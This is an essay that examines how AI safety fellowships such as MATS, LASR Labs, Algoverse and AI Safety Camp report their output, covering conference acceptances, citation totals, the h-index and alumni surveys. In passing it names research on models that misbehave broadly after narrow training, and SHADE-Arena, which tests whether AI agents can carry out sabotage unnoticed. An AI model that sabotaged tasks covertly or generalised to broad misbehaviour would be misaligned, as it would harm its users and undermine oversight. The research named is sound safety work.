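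The attempts aren't independent, though, because a weak paper is still weak when it is submitted elsewhere. In the 2021 experiment, one committee rejected roughly 679 papers and the other accepted about 101 of them, or 15% rather than the 23% that independence would imply. An unchanged paper therefore has about a 34% chance of acceptance over two attempts, compared with 41% under independence. A third attempt would add less again, since two committees would already have rejected the paper. Authors get detailed criticism with each rejection, however, and a paper revised in response may do better than 15%.

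According to ICML, noisy scores also encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. Many workshops at the same conference allow parallel submissions, so authors can try several without waiting for a decision from the first. Algoverse, a research program for students, lists nine NeurIPS 2025 papers under two headings each.

Resubmission is legitimate, but readers learn less from a paper's main-track acceptance when its authors were willing to try four times. A program could fix this by listing how many submissions each acceptance took, which its fellows already know.

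### LASR Labs' record

LASR Labs is a good test case because it reports acceptances as a share of a cohort's papers, which also shows how many were not accepted. In its call for summer 2025, it said that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that all five papers from 2024 were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. In a later call, it reported that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort.

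The 2023 figure combines two very different filters, and readers can't tell how many of the four groups passed the harder one. The 2024 figure is clear but hard to interpret without knowing how selective those workshops were or how many each team tried. If the workshops accepted 60% of papers and each team tried once, the chance of all five papers being accepted would be 8%. With three independent attempts per team, it would be 72%. At the usual 5% threshold, five successes out of five are compatible with an acceptance chance as low as 55% per paper.

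The 2025 result is the strongest of the three. LASR Labs has since specified that it had three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025. If those three are the half in question, the cohort wrote six papers. Six submissions with average odds of acceptance would produce three or more acceptances 16% of the time. The calls are also consistent with one of the three papers coming from an earlier cohort, which would make the half two papers out of four. Average submissions would do at least as well 25% of the time. Either way, the cohort's acceptance rate was above average, but luck could explain the difference.

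One of LASR's three papers was selected for an oral presentation, which is harder to attribute to luck. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 77 orals among 5,275 accepted papers, and about one in 280 submissions became an oral. An oral is good evidence about that paper but weaker evidence about the program, because one exceptional team could produce it and LASR's wording doesn't make clear which cohort the team belonged to.

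The move from workshops to the main conference may be progress, but the calendar probably helped. The 2024 papers came from a summer program. A team that finishes in mid-October, as LASR's summer 2026 teams did, has missed a late-September ICLR deadline. The next deadline among ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS is ICML's, which *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives as January 22. LASR's next program ends on April 9, which would leave almost four weeks before the NeurIPS deadline if it falls at the same time as in 2026. Spring teams can submit directly to a main track while the work is fresh and the team is still in touch.

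### Papers "at NeurIPS"

The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) counts main-track and workshop papers separately in its conference announcements. In 2025 it announced 51 papers at NeurIPS and specified in the same line that 38 were main-track and 13 were workshop papers (MCML, 2025). The following year it reported 94 main-track and 16 workshop papers (MCML, 2026), and its ICML 2026 announcement listed 72 and 16. MCML is a large research center, so its totals are not a benchmark for fellowships, but any program could copy this simple format.

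Algoverse (2025), by contrast, announced that NeurIPS 2025 had accepted "60 unique papers" by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. It called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field. A reader who assumed that all 60 were main-track papers would conclude that a student program had overtaken MCML, which had 38.

The papers listed under the announcement, however, all appear to be workshop papers. The list sorts them under 24 headings, none of which is the main track. One heading is "Language Agents Workshop", and two others, LockLLM and Reliable ML, match workshops that MCML names in its own list. A fourth, "Entity Reasoning", is probably a misreading of ER, MCML's abbreviation for the workshop on Efficient Reasoning, since the papers under it are about pruning and stopping a model's reasoning early. The list has 63 entries, but nine are repeats, which leaves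 54 papers, six short of 60. Algoverse called the list ongoing, so the other six may not have been added yet.

The words "spotlight" and "oral" are just as ambiguous. Algoverse lists one paper, on language models that develop broad misbehavior after narrow training, as a spotlight under one heading and an oral under another. Two separate workshops gave it those distinctions. The paper isn't one of the 77 orals in the main program, though someone skimming a CV could easily think so.

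Even "main conference" papers can go through different selection processes. The main poster sessions at NeurIPS 2025 also included papers from the Datasets and Benchmarks track and the Position Paper track, each with its own chairs and criteria. MCML's list of 38 includes several new datasets and benchmarks, which may have come through the Datasets and Benchmarks track. In 2026, the conference also invited 88 journal papers for presentation (NeurIPS, 2026). Those papers had passed a rigorous review by the journals rather than by NeurIPS.

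### The case for and against forum posts

A list limited to main-track papers, workshop papers and preprints leaves out much of what fellows write, since LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication among MATS alumni. For some kinds of work, a post is a better choice than a paper.

The most obvious reason to post on these forums is speed. A post can appear the day a fellow finishes it, whereas a main-track conference decision takes four or five months. Frontier models change so quickly that a finding about one may be out of date before a conference has accepted it. Researchers at AI companies and safety organizations also read these forums, and a fellow who wants advice on a half-finished method will often get it there from someone who has tried the same thing.

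A fellow who spends ten weeks showing that a promising technique fails can save others the same ten weeks, but conference reviewers have tended to find such negative results unexciting. That is now a weaker reason to publish them elsewhere, because NeurIPS 2026 asked authors to choose a contribution type and told reviewers to judge novelty relative to it, as *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes. A short post still suits a single failed experiment better than a nine-page paper does.

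The argument against relying on forum feedback is that nobody is obliged to check a post. A conference has to find reviewers for every paper that reaches review, including the dull ones. A forum post with a serious error in its code may get 50 upvotes without anyone opening the code. Votes also depend on how well known the author is and how much readers like the conclusion. When a commenter does find a fatal flaw, the post stays on the program's list with no mention of the flaw.

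The absence of review matters most to readers who can't judge the work themselves. ICLR gives this as one purpose of peer review: it communicates credibility to non-experts who have to make decisions based on research. Funders and officials are often in that position. A specialist can read a forum post and decide in half an hour whether it is any good, so for a specialist the venue hardly matters. (A program could also pay such people to read its posts, which would supply the missing check at some cost.)

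One reason to give posts their own subtotal is that leaving them out of a program's count would penalize fellows who chose the format that suited their results.

### AI-written papers and the new rules

All these filters worked partly because writing a paper took effort. Producing a competent-looking manuscript used to take weeks, which discouraged people with nothing to report. ICLR's chairs now describe AI systems that can generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who can't understand or verify the claims in them.

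Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the previous year's total, and attached a post in which the AI researcher Denny Zhou wrote that the number exceeded all earlier years combined. If ICLR accepts as many papers as in 2026, its acceptance rate will fall to about 9%, and a fellowship's acceptance rate could drop sharply even if its papers are as good as before. If ICLR keeps its rate at 27%, it will accept about 16,000 papers, and acceptance will be a weaker achievement because many of the competing papers would have had little chance in any year.

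Reviewers are also under pressure, and some use AI to write their reviews, so a paper may pass or fail without an expert having read it closely. ICML 2026 had different policies on AI use in reviewing, and Voss reports a study of them that found a difference of just 0.002 points in scores across 24,661 submissions. That result offers little reassurance, because it could mean that AI help has little effect or that reviewers ignored the rules.

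A well-organized paper is also weaker evidence to a reviewer or employer that its authors are careful researchers, now that AI tools can help with revision. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues) describes one such tool, which gives authors feedback on their manuscripts. STOC, ICML and NeurIPS tried it before ICLR did. Such tools probably improve papers by catching mistakes before submission.

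Conferences have responded with several new rules:

- ICLR 2026 used software to find references to documents that don't exist. After people had checked the flagged papers, the chairs rejected all the confirmed cases without further review.
- ICML 2026 took aim at "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.
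- ICLR 2027 allows no author more than 20 papers. It also allows each author at most one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, and ICLR rejects any excess at random.
- AISTATS, a smaller machine learning and statistics conference, limits authors who have never had a paper accepted there or at the three large conferences to three submissions in 2027.

The rule about unqualified authors affects fellowships unevenly. A fellow whose mentor has published at a major venue can submit as before, but a team of newcomers with less experienced supervisors can submit only one paper per person, however good its other papers are. The rule will widen the gap in acceptances between programs with well-known mentors and those without, for reasons unrelated to what the fellows did. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that it also gives established researchers an opening to offer "gift authorships" on work they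 didn't contribute to. That makes a mentor's name on a fellowship paper even weaker evidence of what the mentor did.

Preprint servers have also become stricter. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because AI had made such papers easy to produce. Ordinary research papers are exempt. The change mostly affects fellows who work on governance, who often write position papers. Work they could have posted on arXiv in 2024 may now appear only on a forum or an organization's website, so a program that counts arXiv papers would record a fall in output.

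## What citation totals and the h-index show

A paper can collect citations whether it appeared at a main conference, at a workshop or only on arXiv, so its count doesn't depend on one committee's decision. MATS advertises more than 17,000 citations and an organizational h-index of 59. Both figures depend heavily on how old the papers are and on a few very popular ones.

### How an index counts citations

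A citation index collects documents, extracts their reference lists and matches each reference to a work. A paper's citation count is wrong if the index misses a citing document or matches a reference to the wrong work.

Three free indexes cover most AI research. Google Scholar crawls the web for anything that looks like scholarship, including theses, preprints and PDFs on personal websites, and usually gives the highest counts. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines publishers' records with preprints and lets anyone download its counts in bulk. OpenAlex, an open catalogue run by a nonprofit, draws largely on records that publishers and repositories register. Their coverage differs, so one program's Google Scholar total is not comparable with another's OpenAlex total.

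MATS's headline citation total appears to come from Google Scholar. In an announcement of the summer 2026 program, Eric Dhan, who works on MATS's operations, linked the figure of 7,800 to a Google Scholar profile. A profile's owner chooses which works to list and can merge duplicates, and Google Scholar updates the counts automatically. MATS's other announcement for the same cohort gave 7,400, and a few weeks of new citations could explain the difference.

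Matching references is hard because AI researchers often publish the same work several times. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on arXiv in September and revised it twice within three weeks. The Alignment Forum version had "Directions" in the title instead of "Features". Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues also presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. The ICLR 2024 version had a different first author and is cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues. If an index treats the 2023 and 2024 versions as separate works, it splits their citations, and a document that cites both adds two to the total instead of one.

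Sometimes it isn't clear whether two versions should count as one work. The finding that narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly appeared in a preprint in February 2025, then in an ICLR workshop paper by Betley and colleagues (2025) and an ICML paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). Betley, Warncke, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) later published an article in *Nature* with a new title and a synthesis of later studies. MATS reasonably lists the preprint and the *Nature* article separately, so one finding can contribute two papers to an h-index.

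Citation indexes handle forum posts badly. The MATS work on activation engineering, a way of steering a model by editing its internal activity, first appeared as a post in May 2023. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page lists the post with 436 points and 97 comments. The arXiv paper came out in August, and a September link to it on LessWrong uses an earlier title. An index may not connect a reference to the May post with the later paper. Indexes also generally don't count forum posts' citations of papers, so citation totals miss much of the discussion on the sites where fellows publish most.

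### Why the total keeps rising

A citation total almost never falls. Old papers continue to gain citations, so a program's total would keep rising for years even if the program closed.

In MATS's call for winter 2026, the figures were 5,200 citations for 115 works, an average of 45 per work. About 14 months later, in November 2026, they were 17,000 citations for 215 works, an average of 79. New papers start with no citations and lower the average, so something else must have raised it.

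The effect of ageing is easiest to see between June and November 2026, when MATS's count of works rose by only about 15 but its citations rose by 4,700, or 38%. Papers on the winter 2025 cohort's list averaged 19 citations by about the middle of 2026. If the 15 new works averaged the same, they would account for about 280 of the 4,700 citations, and the older works would have gained about 36% in roughly six months. If the original 115 works had grown at that pace for all 14 months, they would have risen from 5,200 citations to about 10,600.

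| Source of growth over 14 months | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing of the original 115 works | 5,400 | 46% |
| 100 new works with 19 citations each | 1,900 | 16% |
| Unexplained | 4,500 | 38% |

Changed definitions, such as the move from "arXiv papers" to "publications", could account for many of the unexplained citations. MATS may also have added older works to its profile, and a few of the new papers may have been cited far more than average. The estimate is rough because MATS probably added more than 15 works after June and Google Scholar's counts may be higher than those on the cohort pages. Doubling the allowance for each new paper would still leave about 3,000 citations unexplained.

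A paper can also gain citations faster as it ages because its field is growing. If a conference receives three times as many papers, there are three times as many reference lists, and a paper from 2023 can collect more citations each year without becoming more useful.

Age also has the largest effect on comparisons between cohorts. The table gives mean citations (apparently per person) from MATS's tracker of alumni publications as of May 2026, alongside the median number of publications.

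| Cohort | Main program only: mean citations | Median publications | Extension: mean citations | Median publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2024) | 41.7 | 1 | 45.9 | 1 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 33.0 | 1 | 37.8 | 3 |
| 7 (winter 2025) | 10.3 | 2 | 18.9 | 2 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 0.9 | 0 | 8.3 | 1 |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 2.2 | 0 | none yet | none yet |

The typical extension fellow in cohort 6 had three publications, compared with one in cohort 5, but the earlier group still averaged more citations. The roughly twentyfold drop in citations between cohorts 5 and 9 in the table does not mean that MATS fellows became that much worse.

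The analysis gives no median citation count. If the means include everyone, the median must be zero for cohort 9 and for the main-program group of cohort 8, because more than half the people in each group had no publications. In cohort 9, a mean of 2.2 across 87 people comes to about 190 citations, all to work by 12 fellows.

### A few papers collect most of the citations

MATS's cohort pages give a citation count for each paper but don't name the index the counts come from. The figures below are from its lists for winter 2022–23, summer 2023 and winter 2025, as of about mid-2026.

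| Cohort list | Papers with a count | Citations | Mean | Median | Share of the top two papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 8 | 2,554 | 319 | 266 | 56% |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 3,857 | 214 | 56 | 51% |
| Winter 2025 | 46 | 857 | 19 | 8 | 29% |

The mean for summer 2023 is 214 citations, almost four times the median of 56. Most of the gap comes from two papers, the sparse autoencoder paper (1,062 citations) and *Representation Engineering* (924). Without them, the mean would fall to 117 and the median to about 51.

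MATS puts four well-known papers at the top of its research page. The latest citation counts on its site are 1,062 for sparse autoencoders, 757 for sycophancy, 475 for activation engineering and 127 for emergent misalignment. Together, these papers make up 2% of the works but have 2,421 citations, or 14% of the 17,000. Their true share in November was probably higher, because these counts are several months older than the total. The count for *Emergent Misalignment* is especially likely to be out of date, since MATS's page for the paper already showed 127 in about June.

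Emergent misalignment isn't yet among the most cited of these papers. The six most cited papers on the two earliest lists have 4,350 citations, about a quarter of MATS's total. The same people also appear repeatedly. For example, MATS marks Meg Tong as a fellow on four papers with 2,012 citations in total, more than twice as many as the entire winter 2025 list. All four papers have several other authors, so the citations aren't for Tong's work alone.

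A funder who thinks that a few breakthroughs produce most of the value of research may reasonably care more about the total than the median. But hits are so rare that which cohort gets one is a matter of luck. Suppose every cohort writes 19 papers of the same expected quality, and one paper in 20 becomes a hit. Then 38% of cohorts will have no hits and 25% will have at least two.

### An h-index for ten papers

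The h-index is supposed to limit the influence of a single hit. To calculate it, put the papers in order of citations and go down the list for as long as each paper has at least as many citations as its rank. Here are ten invented papers with 242 citations in total:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 120 | 45 | 30 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

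The sixth paper has 8 citations, which is enough, but the seventh has only 6, so the h-index is 6. It would still be 6 if the top paper had 12,000 citations instead of 120.

Now suppose the program closes and every paper's citation count doubles over the next two years. The eighth paper then has 10 citations and the ninth has 8, so the h-index rises to 8. If the program instead merges with an identical one, the merged program has two papers with 120 citations, two with 45 and so on. Its h-index is 9, even though the average number of citations per paper is the same as before.

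The h-index can't exceed the number of papers, so a small program can't get a high one however good its papers are. The winter 2022–23 list has eight papers and an h-index of 8, the maximum possible. The winter 2025 list has an h-index of 14, although its median paper has 8 citations, compared with 266 for the earlier list.

MATS's organizational h-index also adds little information beyond its citation total. The h-index rose from 32 to 59, a factor of 1.84, while the square root of the citation total rose by a factor of 1.81. Multiplying the starting h-index by 1.81 gives a prediction of 58.

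The h-index of 59 is also hard for an outsider to reproduce. It requires 59 papers with at least 59 citations each, but only 20 of the 72 papers in the earlier table had that many by about mid-2026. The other 39 may come from other cohorts, from papers that have passed 59 since, or from higher counts on Google Scholar. A public list of the works in the profile would settle the question.

### Adjusting for field and year

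The usual correction for age divides a paper's citations, *c*, by *e*, the average for papers of the same type from the same field and year. A program's score is the mean of these ratios over its *n* papers:

score = (*c*₁/*e*₁ + *c*₂/*e*₂ + … + *c*ₙ/*e*ₙ) / *n*

A paper's normalized citation score is its citation count divided by the average for its field and year, so a score of 1 is average. A 2023 paper with 60 citations scores 3 if the average for that year is 20, and so does a 2025 paper with 15 citations if the average for 2025 is 5.

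The correction works well in a large, stable field such as organic chemistry. In AI safety, someone first has to decide what counts as the field. A paper on sparse autoencoders could be compared with other safety papers, all interpretability papers or all machine learning papers, and each choice gives a different *e*.

In a small field, the program's own papers also raise the average they are compared with. Suppose a field produced 100 papers in one year. A program wrote 18 of them, which averaged 214 citations (the same as the summer 2023 list), and the other 82 averaged 50. The field average is then about 80, and the program scores 2.7. Compared only with other people's papers, it would score 4.3.

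Calendar years are too coarse for such a fast-moving field. By the end of November 2026, a paper from January 2025 had been out for almost twice as long as one from December 2025, but the formula would use the same *e* for both. Grouping papers by quarter would fix this but make the comparison groups even smaller.

An alternative is to report the share of a program's papers that are among the 10% most cited for their field and year. This reduces the effect of skew, because a very highly cited paper counts the same as any other in the top 10%, but defining the field is still a problem.

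### Citations and reviewers' judgments

If citations tracked quality, papers that reviewers liked should later collect more of them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) checked this in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* for NeurIPS 2014, where they had run the two-committee experiment. They looked up citations on Semantic Scholar about seven years later and used log₁₀(1 + citations) to keep a few huge counts from dominating the result. On this scale, going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999.

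| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, accepted papers | 414 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact, accepted papers | 414 | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence, accepted papers | 414 | 0.25 |
| Quality, rejected papers | 680 | 0.22 |

The first correlation is indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.05. Confidence, which has the largest correlation, explains only about 6% of the variation in logged citations. Some of the rejected papers were highly cited, and the most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

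Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives a more favorable reading of the same experiment, in which review scores predict citations better than chance. Both readings can be true, because scores can help separate poor papers from decent ones without separating good papers from excellent ones. The correlation for rejected papers may be biased, because the search found only 680 of the 1,264 and the missing ones probably had few citations.

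Statistical effects explain some of the weak correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers. Two committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.55, so even if citations measured quality perfectly, they couldn't correlate with one committee's scores at much more than 0.74 (the square root of 0.55). Acceptance also removes most of the low scores, which reduces that maximum to about 0.48 among the top quarter of papers if scores are normally distributed. That is still far above the observed 0.05, so noisy reviewing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

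The result doesn't show whether reviewers fail to recognize good work or citations reward something else. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clarity matters, because reviewers feel more confident about well-written papers and other researchers find them easier to use. Reviewers might also feel more confident about familiar topics, which have more researchers who could cite the paper.

All this evidence comes from a general machine learning conference held 12 years ago. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI safety papers, where popularity and importance could diverge more. A paper on a neglected risk may have few readers because few people work on it.

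### What citations can still tell a funder

Citation counts are at least easy to collect. Anyone can look up 200 papers in an afternoon, while experts would need months to read them and would have to be paid. Citations also give some credit to work that conferences undervalue, such as the papers rejected in 2014 that later succeeded.

A program can't easily control its own citation count, since most citations come from people with no stake in it. But MATS is now large enough that citations between its own papers need checking. Its winter 2025 list includes several papers on the limits of sparse autoencoders, a technique that an earlier MATS paper helped to popularize, and at least two that build on emergent misalignment. If each of MATS's 215 works cited five earlier ones from the program, about 1,100 citations, or 6% of the total, would be internal. A program could easily subtract these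 and report both figures.

The best argument for counting citations is that they can show that later research used earlier work. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, from the winter 2025 cohort, uses the WMDP benchmark, which earlier fellows helped to build, to test a method for removing knowledge from models. Other papers have used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for testing whether AI agents can carry out sabotage unnoticed, as a ready-made test environment.

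But a citation count gives a passing mention in an introduction, or a criticism, the same weight as a successful application of the work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, another paper from winter 2025, found that simpler methods did as well as sparse autoencoders at several tasks. A citation of the 2023 paper in such a study still adds one to MATS's total.

A funder could read the passages around 30 randomly chosen citations of a program's papers to see whether other researchers build on the work or mostly mention it in passing. This would take about a day and estimate the share of citations that involve real use to within about 18 percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to tell the two cases apart.

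## What fellows say they would have produced without the program

Counts of papers and citations include work that fellows would have produced anyway. The easiest way to estimate how much is to ask them. MATS has surveyed its fellows several times. Arb Research surveyed AI Safety Camp participants and checked what they later published.

### Four effects on one paper

A program can lead to a paper that would not otherwise exist, make a paper appear sooner, improve it, or cause a fellow to write it instead of something else. This last effect is a form of displacement, which means work that nobody did because a fellow's or mentor's time went into the fellowship.

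Suppose four fellows each publish one paper at the end of a program:

| Fellow | What would have happened without the program | Would this paper exist anyway? | Extra papers after one year | Extra papers after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No paper | No | 1 | 1 |
| B | The same paper, 18 months later | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | The same paper at the same time, with weaker experiments | Yes | 0 | 0 |
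| D | A different paper, equally good, with a university supervisor | No | 0 | 0 |

If the program asks fellows only whether their paper would exist without the program, A and D truthfully answer no, and the program can report that two of the four papers depended on it. After three years, however, the program has added only one paper. The question also doesn't capture the improvement to C's paper or the 18 months B saved.

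For a fellow with one program paper, the program adds 1 − *q* − *d* papers on average by a given date. Here *q* is the chance that some version of the paper would have existed by then without the program, and *d* is the average number of other papers the fellow would have written instead. If *q* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.4, the program added 0.3 papers. That fellow could truthfully say that the paper "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program, even though an average of 0.7 papers would have been written anyway.

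### The 2024 alumni survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. As mentioned earlier, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. MATS also asked how the program had contributed:

| Reported effect of MATS on the publication | Share |
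|---|---|
| "Possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it | 78% |
| Appeared more than six months sooner | 10% |
| Appeared one to six months sooner | 14% |
| "Much higher" quality | 8% |

MATS describes the 78% as a share of respondents, but it can hardly be a share of all 72, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published anything. If it is a share of those 49, it represents 38 people, or 53% of respondents and 24% of all alumni from the four programs.

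The bigger difficulty is that MATS pools "possibly" and "probably" into one category, although they are very different answers. Someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that a paper would never have existed can truthfully answer "possibly". Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programs, points out this pooling in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), though she called MATS one of the most transparent.

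The next table shows how much the pooling matters. In the cautious reading, "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication wouldn't have happened, and "probably" means a 60% chance. In the generous reading, the chances are 50% and 90%. Both readings assume that the other 22% of publications would have happened anyway.

| How the 78% divides | Cautious reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
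| All "possibly" | 16% | 39% |
| Half and half | 31% | 55% |
| All "probably" | 47% | 70% |

The headline figure is therefore consistent with a share anywhere from about one publication in six to more than two in three. The true split is unlikely to be at either extreme, but even if it were 50–50, the implied share would depend heavily on what respondents meant by the words. None of these figures subtracts the other work fellows gave up.

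The shares for speed are also hard to interpret, because respondents who thought their paper wouldn't have existed without the program had little reason to say it appeared sooner. This may partly explain why the shares look low for a program that gives people months of paid research time. The 24% who said the program sped up their paper by at least a month are probably a mix of people who were sure it would have come out eventually and people who ticked several boxes.

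Some alumni ticked several boxes about other achievements, such as founding organizations. MATS quotes a founder of PRISM Eval, an AI evaluation company, who ticked boxes saying that without the program "possibly no version" would have happened, and that the program saved more than six months and made the quality much higher. Those answers are consistent if the founder thought that, without the program, the company might never have existed, or might have started later and been worse. An organizer of two conferences ticked both "<6 months" and ">6 months", which makes sense only if each answer was about a different conference.

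A founder of Timaeus, a research organization, gave the most informative answer in free text. The founder wrote that something like its research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but that MATS probably accelerated it by more than a year. On a yes-or-no question about whether the agenda would have existed anyway, this answer would count as no effect.

Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be entirely counterfactual. That is a reasonable goal if the next few years matter far more than later ones. Given that goal, MATS should want a much better measure of time saved than two boxes on a survey, preferably one that covers careers as well as papers.

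### What fellows expected to do instead

Programs can also ask fellows at the start what they would otherwise be doing, instead of asking later about a finished paper. MATS did this with the 63 fellows in its winter 2024 cohort. Of these, 24% said they would most likely have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% would have done it with one, 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

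Some alternatives were close substitutes for MATS. One fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, another program in Berkeley, or, failing that, continued a PhD. Another expected to do similar research with less mentorship. Seven of the eight fellows who would have had a mentor anyway were students. One fellow, by contrast, would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but admitted this might not have been realistic.

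We can use these answers to estimate roughly how many fellows would have published without MATS. Of the 63 fellows, 32 have at least one work on the cohort's page, and about 23 expected to do alignment research even without the program. For simplicity, we assume that the other 40 would have published nothing on AI safety without it.

| Assumption about the 23 | Would have published anyway | Published only because of MATS |
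|---|---|---|
| They publish at half the cohort's rate | 6 of 32 | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| They publish at the cohort's rate | 12 of 32 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| All of them publish | 23 of 32 | 9 of 32 (28%) |

The bottom row is extreme but less far-fetched than it looks, because people who already had research to do may also be the most likely to publish. The estimate would also change if some of the engineers and students had written safety papers in their spare time. According to MATS's summary, fellows could give several answers, so the 24% and 13% may overlap, although the question asked for one. The estimate depends on how productive fellows would have been without the program, and they can only guess at that.

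In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most significant finding, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. A program full of such people could be reporting the results of good selection as its own effect.

She is probably right that these alumni were unusually motivated, but motivation alone would not have given them a mentor. Their willingness to work unpaid could equally mean that they valued the program highly. When MATS followed up with some alumni who had named low stipends in an earlier survey, a few mentioned savings or the free housing, office and food. All of them also answered after the program, when they knew what they had got out of it.

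What fellows say they would have produced also depends on which part of the program they imagine losing. MATS surveyed the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension phase, collecting 16 replies at the end and 18 more about five months later. Almost all the fellows had extended because they wanted to continue their research, and they generally felt they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main program. Around 75% finished and published a paper, a post or code.

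If those fellows are right, a paper that "would not have happened without MATS" may have depended less on the mentor and the original idea than on having four more months to finish it. A funder might be able to fund those months separately. Many of these fellows already had their own grants for the extension, so another funder can also claim some of the credit.

### The 2025 survey and the publication tracker

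MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which it breaks down by cohort. The table combines the main program and the extension, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the share of each cohort with a publication, as of May 2026, in the tracker of alumni papers described earlier.

| Cohort | Replies | Any publication | Paper at a top conference | Tracker |
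|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (summer 2023) | 10 | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) | not covered |
| 5 (winter 2024) | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) | 65% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 23 | 17 (74%) | 10 (43%) | 76% |
| 7 (winter 2025) | 30 | 22 (73%) | 9 (30%) | 77% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 33 | 12 (36%) | 6 (18%) | 59% |

Altogether, 68 of the 106 (64%) had published, and 35 of those had a paper at a top conference. Respondents reported this themselves, so some may have counted workshop papers.

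MATS warns that the survey is heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and recommends treating it as an upper bound on the program's impact. The tracker is a partial check because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. In cohort 5, all ten respondents had published, compared with 65% of the cohort in the tracker. If ten people had replied at random, the chance that all ten had published would be under 1%. In cohorts 6 and 7, which had more replies, there is almost no gap between respondents and the full cohort. Cohort 8 had published less at the time of the survey mainly because its program had just ended.

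So the skew toward published alumni may be smaller than MATS fears, at least in some cohorts. The comparison is inexact because alumni may count forum posts that the tracker leaves out, and because MATS treated blank answers as "no". It also tests only whether respondents are more likely to have published. Alumni who felt MATS had changed their lives could still have been more likely to reply than equally productive alumni who felt it hadn't.

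### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research (January 2024) asked AI Safety Camp participants for their opinions and also checked their publications. It looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for participants to have published something since.

To estimate how many new researchers the camp had produced, Arb looked for people with no publications before the camp and at least one afterward, not counting the camp project or any follow-on work. It found 21 (20.8%). Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 (7.9%) who plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Neither figure includes participants whose only paper came from the camp project, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many of the camp's own papers would not have existed without it.

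Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four respondents (16.7%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it gave them a nudge in a direction they were already taking.

| Estimate | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Called the camp pivotal, among respondents | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
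| Plausibly changed direction | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal, if no non-respondent would have | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of the four estimates and gave a range of 5–10% for future camps, with 70% confidence. That range is narrow for a sample with only 8 cases out of 101. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%, before allowing for any mistakes about why the eight changed direction.

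Arb estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. Its summary gives figures of $12,000, from the smaller budget and the 5% conversion rate, and $30,000, from the larger budget and the 10% rate. Arb also reports the other two combinations, which give $6,000 and $60,000. At the lowest conversion rate in the table, the cost would be between $37,500 and $187,500.

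The main weakness is that Arb had no comparison group. People who apply to a research camp are often about to start publishing, so some would have published for the first time in those years anyway. If 15 of 101 similar people who didn't attend had also published for the first time, the camp would account for only 6 of the 21. Arb's stricter filter doesn't solve this, because it removes people with research experience rather than people already heading into the field. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety.

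The assessment also has a conflict of interest, because the camp commissioned it and Arb's co-founder, Gavin Leech, is an alumnus. Arb names Leech as a typical example of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. It counts four such people in one place and five in another. If Leech is one of the four, excluding him would lower the survey rate from 4 of 24 (17%) to 3 of 23 (13%).

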